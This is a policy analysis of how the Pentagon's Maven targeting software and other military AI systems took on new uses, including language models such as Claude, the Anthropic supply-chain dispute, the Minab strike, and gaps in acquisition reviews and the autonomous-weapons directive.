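*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits Maven with supporting American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

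NATO bought its own version on March 25, 2025, for the command that runs its operations, according to the NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO (2026) announced that this version reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026. The phrase suggests that the system is installed and working, but it does not indicate how often the system's suggestions are correct. NATO's staff may also divide decisions between people and software differently from an American corps.

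The number of American users also grew quickly, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This growth weakens the safeguard that worked in Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers knew the system well and had engineers beside them. Probasco told DefenseScoop in 2026 that there was still no formalized training because the system was not yet a program of record.

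### Why sources disagree about the program of record

Some sources say that Maven became a program of record in 2023 and others in 2026. They are describing two different things.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, took over much of the original project. NGA's share, called Maven, became a program of record in 2023, on November 7 according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Project Maven* article at wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that people use to plan strikes, was not a program of record when Probasco wrote in August 2024.

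On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a program of record by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). He also moved its oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an order, and there seems to have been no public confirmation since then that the Pentagon completed it.

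The order came nine days into the war with Iran, so the platform was in heavy combat use before it had its own budget line. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", which would be welcome and may still happen. But he also allowed officials to adjust the timeline if any transition task threatened delivery to troops, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The same year's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, so an assessor should ask to see the test reports.

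Probasco thinks Maven would have grown less if it had become a program of record earlier, because its loose structure let it improve quickly. She is probably right, and that structure also explains the missing training.

The order may also lead to another change in Maven's function. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that an information-sharing platform and a command-and-control platform are "two fundamentally different things", and that doing targeting directly from Maven would be "a big deal". By August, the new program team wanted to make Maven a cornerstone of command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

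### What the software does in a strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. His demonstration and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* give a reasonable picture of four steps.

First, the software's computer-vision models look through satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

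Next, a user nominates a target by clicking on a detection and moving it into a targeting workflow, alongside information from other sources. A person decides which detections go forward, but chooses mostly from what the software has highlighted.

The software then matches a weapon to the target. It ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the strike by how quickly they could get there, how far away they are and how much fuel they need, and the user picks one.

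Finally, the system passes on the order. In the Army version that Probasco describes, the request first goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, an analyst can use video on the same screen to judge the damage.

These clicks are part of an older process that involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for units. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop complained that viewers of Stanley's video would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

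Maven is a decision-support system in every public description. Whether or not such software should count as a weapon, it matters how much of a check the human approver provides. The approver sees the options the software ranked highly but may not see why it left others out. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* includes estimates of harm to civilians among the targeting tasks that AI tools can assist with. If the approver relies on such an estimate, one piece of software is partly checking another. RUSI also notes that the amount of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear.

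### How language models got in

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. In a 2023 demonstration of future plans, Palantir showed how an officer might question such a model about a battlefield and get suggested courses of action. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, to classified networks, and Claude later powered the language features in the Maven Smart System.

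Accounts of Claude's role differ. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the other parts work together and doesn't directly recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts could be true, since a user can still get a ranked list through a model that only passes requests between other programs. But the two accounts would lead to different entries under "function" and to different tests. Testers need to check the rankings if the model produces them, whereas if it only translates requests, they need to check that it hasn't dropped a condition such as "outside the city".

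Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, said these models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. That could be very useful, but the models might also turn a run of wrong labels from the vision software into a confident statement about what the enemy is doing, which is harder to check than a box on a picture.

Palantir's Maven Logic lets people build and release new language-model functions without writing code. A unit could give the system a new job in an afternoon, without a new contract or a software update from the company. A rule that requires re-review only for new versions from the supplier would miss this change.

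### What the published numbers show

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. Officials have given many figures on how fast the targeting went.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | Probasco, on Scarlet Dragon | Exercises, and she doesn't give the measure of performance |
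| 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour | Probasco, on Army leaders' hopes | A goal |
| Tenfold speedup from computer vision, then fivefold from language models | Anonymous NGA official, relayed by CSIS | Covers speed only |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS | Staff may have prepared many of them before the war |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House, relayed by Klare | Counts strikes, including any on the wrong place |

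The last figure is equivalent to about 340 targets a day, which is consistent with a separate CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The pace therefore seems well established, though Maven's contribution to it is less certain. Stanley said Maven helped, but Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed.

To reach the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people who divided the work equally and did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to dismiss a rock that the software mislabeled as a truck, but it's not long to find out who is inside a building.

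None of these numbers is an error rate. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military ones, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Anyone assessing the system would want to know how many nominations people rejected, how many strikes hit something other than the intended type of target, and how both figures compare with those for the older, slower method.

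### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Preliminary public findings as of May 2026 indicated that the United States was responsible and that its intelligence data was out of date. The building had once been part of a neighboring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that it had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

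Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear. He reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told The New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. Even if software generated the list, it may have copied an old entry that a human planner would also have copied.

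Defense One infers that Maven let the process run faster than people could verify the data. RUSI attributes the strike to human error in maintaining the data and says AI tools were almost certainly involved in the tracking or planning. Both inferences are plausible, and neither requires the software to have malfunctioned.

The findings suggest a question about scope, however the investigation ends. In 2017 the software labeled objects in video, so a tester could check each label against the picture. The later system also draws on stored records of what a building is for, which even a perfect object detector can't correct. An assessor should ask whether the screen shows the age of each record, and who has to confirm an old one before a strike.

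### Who may limit the use of a model?

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop the limits, and it refused on February 26.

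He responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasons given in court. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cited the company's refusal and its ability to change the model's guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. (News reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.)

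The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander in the middle of an operation can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful mission, and that the government, unlike a company, is accountable to voters for how it fights.

Anthropic replied that it has no "back door" or remote switch to disable Claude. It argued that it had stated its limits openly in the contract, and that the government had skipped the required notice and was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also stressed reliability in decisions to use lethal force. A developer is often well placed to know what its model can't yet do reliably, although it also has commercial and reputational reasons for its choices.

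On August 27 a federal court in California set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main one by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the 2018 law behind the main designation covers a supplier who shapes a product in ways that could deny its function, whatever the motive. It pointed out that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

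Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive or subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also objected that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. The designation stands for now, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree.

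Neither side's contract language would have told an assessor much about Maven. "Any lawful use" is a permission and can't serve as a declared use, because it specifies no function, conditions or human role. A lawful use can also be untested. Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have stopped Claude from helping a person choose among targets, which is roughly what the reports from Iran describe. If the supplier's terms are the only written limits, those limits end when the supplier leaves, as happened with Google. The Pentagon needs to write its own declared use for each model and record any supplier's restrictions next to it.

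Replacing Claude requires new evidence. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them Maven would use. Palantir says its software can work with many models, which makes a swap technically easier, but two models can give different answers to the same question about the same battlefield. The 180 days ran out in early September, so someone should be able to say what tests the replacement passed before then.

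### How the steps added up

| Change | Why it could look modest | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on drone video, 2017 | Saves analysts time | Mislead an analyst |
| Targets passed to artillery, from 2020 | Sends similar detections to another team | Put a wrong target before people ready to fire |
| Weapon matching on the same screen | Replaces eight or nine separate systems | Leave fewer occasions for someone to notice |
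| Language models, from late 2024 | Makes existing data easier to search | Carry one error into a whole list or plan |
| Iran campaign, 2026 | Gives a working system to more users | Repeat an error across hundreds of strikes a day |

Anyone approving one of these changes would naturally have compared it with the previous version. By that standard each change was sensible, and several probably reduced errors, since people make mistakes when they copy coordinates between systems. Only a comparison with the 2017 memo would have shown that a tool meant to relieve tired analysts had become part of how the military chooses targets.

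The move to artillery is the best candidate for scope creep in Maven's history. Senior officers clearly chose it, but no public document shows anyone approving a new declared use, and the published evidence is mostly descriptions and speed figures. Classified test results may well exist. If they do, whether the move counts as scope creep would depend on whether the people who approved it had read them.

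Maven is also spreading to lower-stakes work. Stanley said in September that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A bad supply forecast usually wastes money and time. But the tool that matches weapons to targets already takes fuel into account, so an assessor should check whether it draws on the new logistics data before treating logistics as a separate, safer use.

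## Checking what acquisition reviews ask about intended use

If someone approved Maven's move to the artillery as a new use, the acquisition files should contain the approval. But the officials who review programs mostly ask whether the technology works, what it costs and who will pay for it. Program staff can answer those questions well without anyone comparing the program's present use with its declared use.

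The table lists the gates in the order a project usually reaches them. Few projects go through all of them, and a small drone might go through only two or three. The last column lists what the process seems to require, though a careful official can always ask for more.

| Gate | Who decides | Main documents | Must anyone compare present and declared use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA program start | Office director, then DARPA's director | Answers to the Heilmeier questions | Nothing earlier to compare |
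| DARPA phase decision | DARPA's leaders, advised by the program manager | Results against technical targets | No |
| Transition agreement | Research sponsor and new owner | Deliverables, performance, dates, funding | Only if the two sides choose to |
| Entry to the middle tier | Decision authority, usually in the service | Signed decision memo; data on requirement, schedule, technology and budget | No |
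| Entry to the software pathway | Decision authority, usually in the service | Short statement of needs; user agreement | No |
| Follow-on production | Official who approves the award | Finding that the prototype succeeded | In part: with the prototype's goals |
| Major program milestone | Milestone decision authority | Requirement, acquisition strategy, baseline, test plan | In part: with the current requirement |

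### DARPA's questions and phase decisions

When a program manager answers the Heilmeier questions, there is no earlier use to compare against, so an assessor wants the answers themselves. They are the first internal record of what the sponsor had in mind, and may be franker than the solicitation.

The question about "exams" then shapes the phase decisions. DARPA typically splits a program into phases and sets technical targets for each, and a team that misses them can lose its funding. Suppose the imaginary convoy drone has to find 90 percent of roadblocks by the end of its first phase, and it finds 94 percent. The program moves to the next phase, and nobody at that review has to ask about the parked trucks in the demonstration, because the target covered only roadblocks.

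The best public evidence on these reviews is an old GAO report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). GAO's auditors could not determine how many of the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had reached military users, because DARPA defined and assessed transition too inconsistently. Instead, they analyzed documents from a random sample of ten programs and interviewed officials. DARPA's leaders reviewed programs periodically but did not regularly assess the strategy for transition in those reviews. They left that to program managers, who got little training in it.

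Ten programs are too few to support a precise rate, and the sample excluded failures. The finding about reviews is more reliable because it concerns how DARPA ran all its programs. GAO recommended adding transition strategy to the existing reviews. The Pentagon replied in 2016 that DARPA's director already took part in such discussions throughout a program's life. In 2018 DARPA had no further action planned, so GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented, though DARPA may well do more now.

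A transition strategy covers who might take over the technology and how, so it doesn't declare a use either. But leaders who don't ask who will take over the technology are unlikely to ask how the new owner will use it.

GAO also wanted DARPA to share more technical data from completed programs, mainly to help companies turn the research into products, but the Pentagon refused. The refusal may matter more to an assessor, because a new owner who can't get the old test data can't compare new results with it.

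### What changes hands at transition

A transition agreement specifies what a research sponsor will deliver to the organization taking over the work, how well it has to perform, when it is due, and who pays for the next step. The two sides largely decide its contents themselves. In 2015 GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor DARPA had a defined policy for managing transition, so agreements could vary in how thorough they were.

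This would be a good time for a comparison, because the people who tested the system are talking to the people who want to use it. The available evidence suggests they talk mostly about money. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) examined six of the unit's projects, generally expensive ones, chosen to cover its different technology areas. Five had pre-award papers that identified a possible path to production. These papers generally covered the new owner's role, whether it could support production, and whether funds might be available.

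One of the six, Real-Time Information and Effects, cost $51.3 million and used publicly available data to support troops, "particularly for targeting activities". The unit took the project on because its military partner had already budgeted for a follow-on award. That budget is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how often the software would direct troops to the wrong target. GAO was not looking for evidence of such errors, and six hand-picked projects can't represent the rest, so the papers may contain more than GAO's account suggests.

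Published transition rates don't fill the gap. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026) gives the Pentagon's figures for three prototyping programs. In fiscal 2023, 42 of 50 projects transitioned (84 percent), and in fiscal 2024, 11 of 14 did (79 percent). The apparent drop means little because one program accounted for 23 of the 50 projects in fiscal 2023 and had no results yet for fiscal 2024.

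The research office counted a project as transitioned if its prototype went to a service's program of record. By that measure, the convoy drone would be a success whether the Army adopted it to check roads or to direct mortars. The Defense Innovation Unit's rate of 51 percent is lower but not comparable, because it is the share of projects with at least one completed prototype that led to a production award. Of the 450 agreements awarded between fiscal 2016 and 2023, 62 had reached production.

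The Pentagon also lacks a full list of projects. An official in its research office estimated that data collection captures only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology development. In 2013, GAO found that most of the transition programs it reviewed did not track projects after handover, which is when a unit is most likely to discover a new use.

### Entering the middle tier with unfinished technology

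A middle-tier effort generally starts when the decision authority signs a memorandum. The service also has to send the Defense Secretary's office data on the requirement, quantity, schedule, technology and budget. The requirement is useful to an assessor, but the service can write it to fit the use it wants now.

The policy is vague about which programs may enter the pathway. The pathway is not meant for programs that mainly develop technology, yet programs may use it to mature a capability before moving to another pathway. An official could cite the policy to either admit or reject a program that is still developing its technology.

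GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some of them at readiness level 3 or 4. GAO treated a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites. It reviewed program documents, sent program offices a questionnaire and interviewed officials.

GAO adds that technologies remain immature in seven of the eight programs "currently on the pathway". It reviewed 23 current middle-tier programs, so the eight seem to be the ones that entered the pathway with immature technology and are still on it.

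These are some of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. Roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were active in February 2026, most of them smaller, and the share that started too early may not be 45 percent across that whole group.

A program can have immature technology without scope creep. It can start with a sensor that barely works, spend five years working on it, and use it for exactly the job it declared at the start. If Maven had a problem, it was the opposite one, because its software was already in daily use when the corps gave it a new job. The count of 18 programs therefore can't serve as even a rough estimate of how many cases of scope creep there were.

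The figures are more useful for showing whether anyone had to state what the technology was for. The Pentagon's guidebook on readiness calls a technology critical if the system depends on it and either the technology "or its application" is new or poses major technical risk. Under that definition, old software in a new role should count as critical, and someone should then assess whether it is ready for that role. If Maven's team had applied the definition in 2020, sending detections to the artillery would have been a strong reason to assess the software again. The definition is probably the closest the whole acquisition process comes to comparing uses, though it was written to identify technical risk.

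This check works only if the program identifies its critical technologies. GAO found that 11 programs had started on the middle tier since 2018 without identifying any, and without planning to do so later. One was the XM30, the Army's new infantry fighting vehicle. Seven years after putting it on the pathway, the Army identified the vehicle's critical technologies and judged several of them immature. A new application could have gone unnoticed at the entry decision in any of the 11 programs, although nothing here suggests that the XM30's purpose changed.

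Unfinished technology may also push a program towards a different use, although GAO didn't measure this. If a targeting sensor isn't ready after four years, the program office will be tempted to field the parts that work and find another use for them. This can be sensible, and GAO itself wants programs to deliver a small first version and leave immature parts for later, but 14 of the 23 current programs had no plan to do so. Someone still has to rewrite the declared use to match the parts that are fielded.

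The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs start with mature technology or develop immature technology separately. Following the recommendation would remove some of that pressure but would not add a question about intended use to the reviews.

### The software pathway and its annual question

In March 2025 Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapon systems. Programs on it write short requirements documents and sign user agreements meant to keep operating units involved during development. The policy also calls for assessing, at least once a year after fielding, whether the software has been worth the investment.

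That yearly judgment could catch a change of use better than a one-time approval, because users know what they do with a product. Unfortunately, it covers the product's value rather than changes in its use. The artillery officers who worked with Maven would have given it excellent marks in 2021, and deservedly. It would take little effort to also ask users what they use the product for now that they didn't use it for a year ago.

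Programs outside the software pathway could borrow the idea of a formal agreement with users. Of 48 programs that GAO checked against good practice in product development, 45 used or planned to use user feedback, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement with users. In December 2025 GAO found that the software pathway's policies contained some good testing practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, that were largely missing from the policies for the middle tier and major programs.

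### Production after a successful prototype

Before a company can move to production without a second competition, an official has to find that its prototype succeeded. The natural reading of success is that the prototype met the goals in its agreement. The official can check the prototype against those earlier goals without asking whether the production units will do the same job.

The Pentagon's 2018 guide to other transaction agreements was looser still, because it also let an official base a finding of success on an unexpected result that was good enough to justify production. This rule is reasonable for research, where the best results are often surprises, but it also lets a prototype go into production for a job that nobody listed in the agreement. An assessor should ask for the written finding and check which ground the official used.

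The original goals can be broad too. The Defense Innovation Unit turns a military partner's needs into "a broadly written statement of the problem", and officials told GAO that they value not having fixed requirements. For a project on secure communications across satellites, the unit received 132 proposals, made nine awards and kept adding awards as it identified new needs. In another project, which used commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation, three agreements served separate customers with different interests.

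This openness attracts companies and ideas, and writing a detailed requirement too early would lose much of that benefit. But the assessor can't take the declared use from the project as a whole, so each agreement needs its own record, with the date and the customer.

Dates matter because a prototype can go into production years after it is finished. In 2019, two companies completed small underwater vehicles for finding and identifying objects on the seabed. The Navy gave one of them a production contract in 2023, and the other design remained available. In those four years, the waters the Navy wanted to search or the objects it wanted to find could have changed. The old trials might still apply, but someone should check whether the trial conditions match the uses in the production contract.

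### Major program milestones

A program normally counts as major when the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research and testing or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. It then has up to three milestones, roughly when work begins on maturing the technology, on full development and on production. The milestone decision authority approves the acquisition strategy and holds the program to a baseline for cost, schedule and performance.

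Acquisition review is the strongest of the gates. Officials compare the system with a written requirement, and boards review changes to that requirement, though mainly for their effects on cost and schedule.

However, the comparison with the requirement starts too late. If the Army has already written "route reconnaissance" to include vehicles beside the road, a drone that finds trucks will meet the requirement. The milestone authority would learn that the desert trials covered only roadblocks if it asked where the evidence came from, but the comparison does not require it to ask.

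Many autonomy projects also never count as major programs. Cheap drones may stay under the cost thresholds, and the law excludes middle-tier efforts from the definition whatever they cost. A new function added as an upgrade may not go through a milestone.

GAO objects to the fixed requirements that make this gate useful. It argues that programs set them years in advance, build to them slowly and risk delivering something obsolete, and it prefers requirements that change as teams learn what works. GAO is probably right, but the comparison can still work if a team revises the declared use with each version and keeps every revision with the tests that supported it. Without those records, reviewers can compare the system only with its latest requirement, which will always match what the system does now.

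### What the reforms change

The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 aims to shift management from individual programs to portfolios of related capabilities. It would also have officials use critical technologies, and plans for maturing them, to oversee middle-tier programs. This would help with scope because, if programs actually have to name their critical technologies, more of them will have to say when an application is new.

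Other parts of the strategy could make changes harder to see. It suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could focus solely on integration, or whether components work together. Such an assessment could miss a component that works well with the others but is unsuitable for the job. The strategy also calls for replacing the analysis of alternatives, an often slow study that compares ways of meeting a military need and requires someone to write that need down.

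The Pentagon is also exploring a new pathway for whole kill chains, the linked sensors, software and weapons that take a force from finding a target to striking it. It aims to build and deliver a kill chain within 24 months of a request, using commercial products. Each product could arrive with its own declared use and a good test record, but, as with Maven's object detectors, the whole chain would need a declared use too.

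Congress has pushed in the same direction. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the acquisition system to provide capabilities "expeditiously", put users' needs first, and check that it does so through direct engagement and experimentation. Experiments with users are a good way to find new uses, so more experiments will mean that the declared use needs updating more often.

### One manager for most drones

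Hegseth's order for a single portfolio manager does more than any of this to change who makes the decisions. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), dated June 29, the manager develops requirements, sets safety certification standards, serves as milestone decision authority, determines when systems are ready for mass production, and oversees operational testing. The manager can also stop the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

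The portfolio covers small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, defenses against drones, and the AI and swarming software for uncrewed systems. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that current major programs stay with the services, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft, two large Navy drones and the Navy's medium uncrewed ship. The imaginary convoy drone would probably go to the new manager, while the successors to DARPA's dogfights and Sea Hunter would not. If the same autonomy software were used on a small drone and a combat jet, two different authorities would be responsible for it, and each might assume that the other had checked the change of use.

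For the systems it does cover, the arrangement can keep one record across platforms, as a single Navy office could. Within 90 days of appointment, the manager must identify every program in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule, resources, staff, industry performance and "operational impacts". The list doesn't include intended use, although "operational impacts" comes close. Within 120 days, the manager must also give the deputy secretary "criteria and milestones for production gates". Those criteria would be a good place to require a comparison.

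The disadvantage is that one office would write the requirement, judge whether the system meets it and answer for late delivery. Hegseth told the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager under that pressure will find it easier to adjust a requirement than to hold up production. There are some outside checks. The deputy secretary chairs a board that oversees the portfolio and gets quarterly updates on test outcomes, and Hegseth or his deputy can give any program a different milestone authority. The under secretary for policy still runs autonomy policy, including the senior review for certain weapons, but must now coordinate it with the manager.

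The Navy has copied the model. It set up its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems on August 5, according to the Department of the Navy (2026), to bring development, requirements and acquisition together after years of fragmented practices that "dispersed accountability". This is a fair answer to GAO's complaint that nobody knew who was responsible. It is less clear how the two managers will split decisions on a Navy drone boat, and that split should be put in writing before the next boat changes mission.

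### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which doesn't exist yet, would bring decisions closer to the people who use the systems. Vincent reports that the planning team wants it to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027, and was due to discuss acquisition and "service-like" powers with Congress by the end of 2026. Creating a command of this kind requires a law. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planners' memo, so the command's staff could gain some acquisition powers without Congress voting on the whole arrangement.

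*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up its own component of the command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

If the command gets the power to buy what it uses, it will resemble Special Operations Command, which already has its own acquisition powers. This can work well, because a unit that finds a fault can reach the person who pays for the fix, and that person will hear quickly about a new use. But the officer who wants the new use and the official who approves it might work for the same general. The command's approved mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build" uncrewed capabilities and to "operationalize adaptation".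 Uses widen through adaptation, so the command should settle early who has to agree when an adapted system takes on a safety-critical role.

For now, an assessor should record each system's decision authority and the date, and check it again before relying on it. A program could plausibly have had three decision authorities in 2026 and 2027: a service official, the portfolio manager and someone with powers delegated to the new command. The declared use could get lost in either handover, as it can between DARPA and the Army.

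### Speed and independent checks

The case for speed is strong. Hegseth points out in his memo that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them in quantity. GAO, which has no stake in the new offices, found that major programs that had reached an initial capability took about 11 years on average, and that those still working toward one expected to take more than 12. The Army canceled its M-10 Booker armored vehicle after more than seven years of development. Delay also gets soldiers killed, because they keep clearing mines and scouting roads themselves until a robot is approved.

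This doesn't show that asking about use causes the delay. The programs GAO reviewed attributed their delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other things. GAO's best example of speed is the F-15EX fighter, which reached full-rate production within five years, partly because it entered the middle tier with mature technology.

Independent checks matter because a program office that has promised a date and a unit that badly wants the system will both tend to interpret old test results generously. The Pentagon's independent test office is supposed to be less invested, but Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list in February included just 15 of the roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. The office's staff warned that the services could use rapid pathways to avoid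 tests that the law requires. The warning doesn't prove that any service has done so, and the staff have an interest in their office's role, but they are well placed to know.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, which could leave troops with weapons that have "undocumented shortfalls." A change of use can create such a shortfall, because a report that is accurate about the old use may not cover the new one.

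Independent testers can also miss a change in intended use if they work only from the latest requirement. They need the original declared use and the earlier test records, which DARPA and the innovation offices may not pass on.

The two cases conflict more over the testing that follows the comparison than over the comparison itself. Someone who knows the convoy drone could fill in the five headings for its old and new uses in an afternoon, and would see at once that a mortar crew had replaced a driver. The tests this change requires could take months. A commander in real need might decide not to wait, as the Pentagon did when it sent the stealth fighter into production early, but would at least know that the trials had covered only roads.

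## Checking whether a new use triggers a weapons review

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a review when the mortar team starts using the convoy drone's truck sightings. The drone is unarmed and the mortar rounds are unguided, and the directive excludes both. Neither machine has changed, so there is probably no reason to reopen the mortar's legal approval either. The officials who review autonomous weapons would therefore never see this new use, even though it could kill a civilian driver.

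The directive covers many other changes, and some of its wording on new missions is quite strong. An assessor can check whether it applies to a proposed use by asking a short series of questions.

### Working through the questions

The Department of Defense included a flow chart in the 2023 directive to help program staff determine whether they need a senior review. The chart starts with a weapon system that someone wants to develop or field, so an assessor first has to determine whether the system is a weapon system. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator guides by hand, or any other system that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

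For a weapon system, the assessor next needs to establish who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it has no mode meant for autonomous operation. A missile launcher with an autonomous setting would therefore need the review, even if crews normally leave that setting off. The assessor should check which modes the software contains as well as which ones crews use.

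Three kinds of autonomous weapons are also exempt. The first defends a base, vehicle or ship with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, and the second defends uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For both, an operator must be able to step in and stop the weapon, and the targets must be "materiel", which roughly means equipment rather than people. The third kind, such as a device that stops a truck's engine with microwaves, uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

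The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for crewed vehicles. The crewed exemption is limited to "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and the uncrewed exemption contains neither phrase.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must all approve it again before fielding.

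In a major program, formal development begins at the second of the three milestones. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. A research project can therefore build and test an armed prototype that picks its own targets before needing either approval. A middle-tier program may not have a phase by that name, so its staff have to judge when the first approval is due. It is easier to tell when the second is due, because the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes that a unit takes into operational use.

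Before formal development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that test plans are in place. Before fielding, they must verify that the tests took place under realistic conditions and that someone is monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". The requirement to monitor for changes in use is valuable because few Pentagon rules include one, but it applies only to weapons that go through the senior review. For other weapons, the directive requires monitoring for changes in design or environment, but not use.

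Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit. Even with a waiver, the separate rules on testing still apply, and the service must still have lawyers review the weapon. The deputy secretary also chairs the board that oversees the Pentagon's new drone portfolio, so the person who decides whether to waive the review also answers for slow deliveries.

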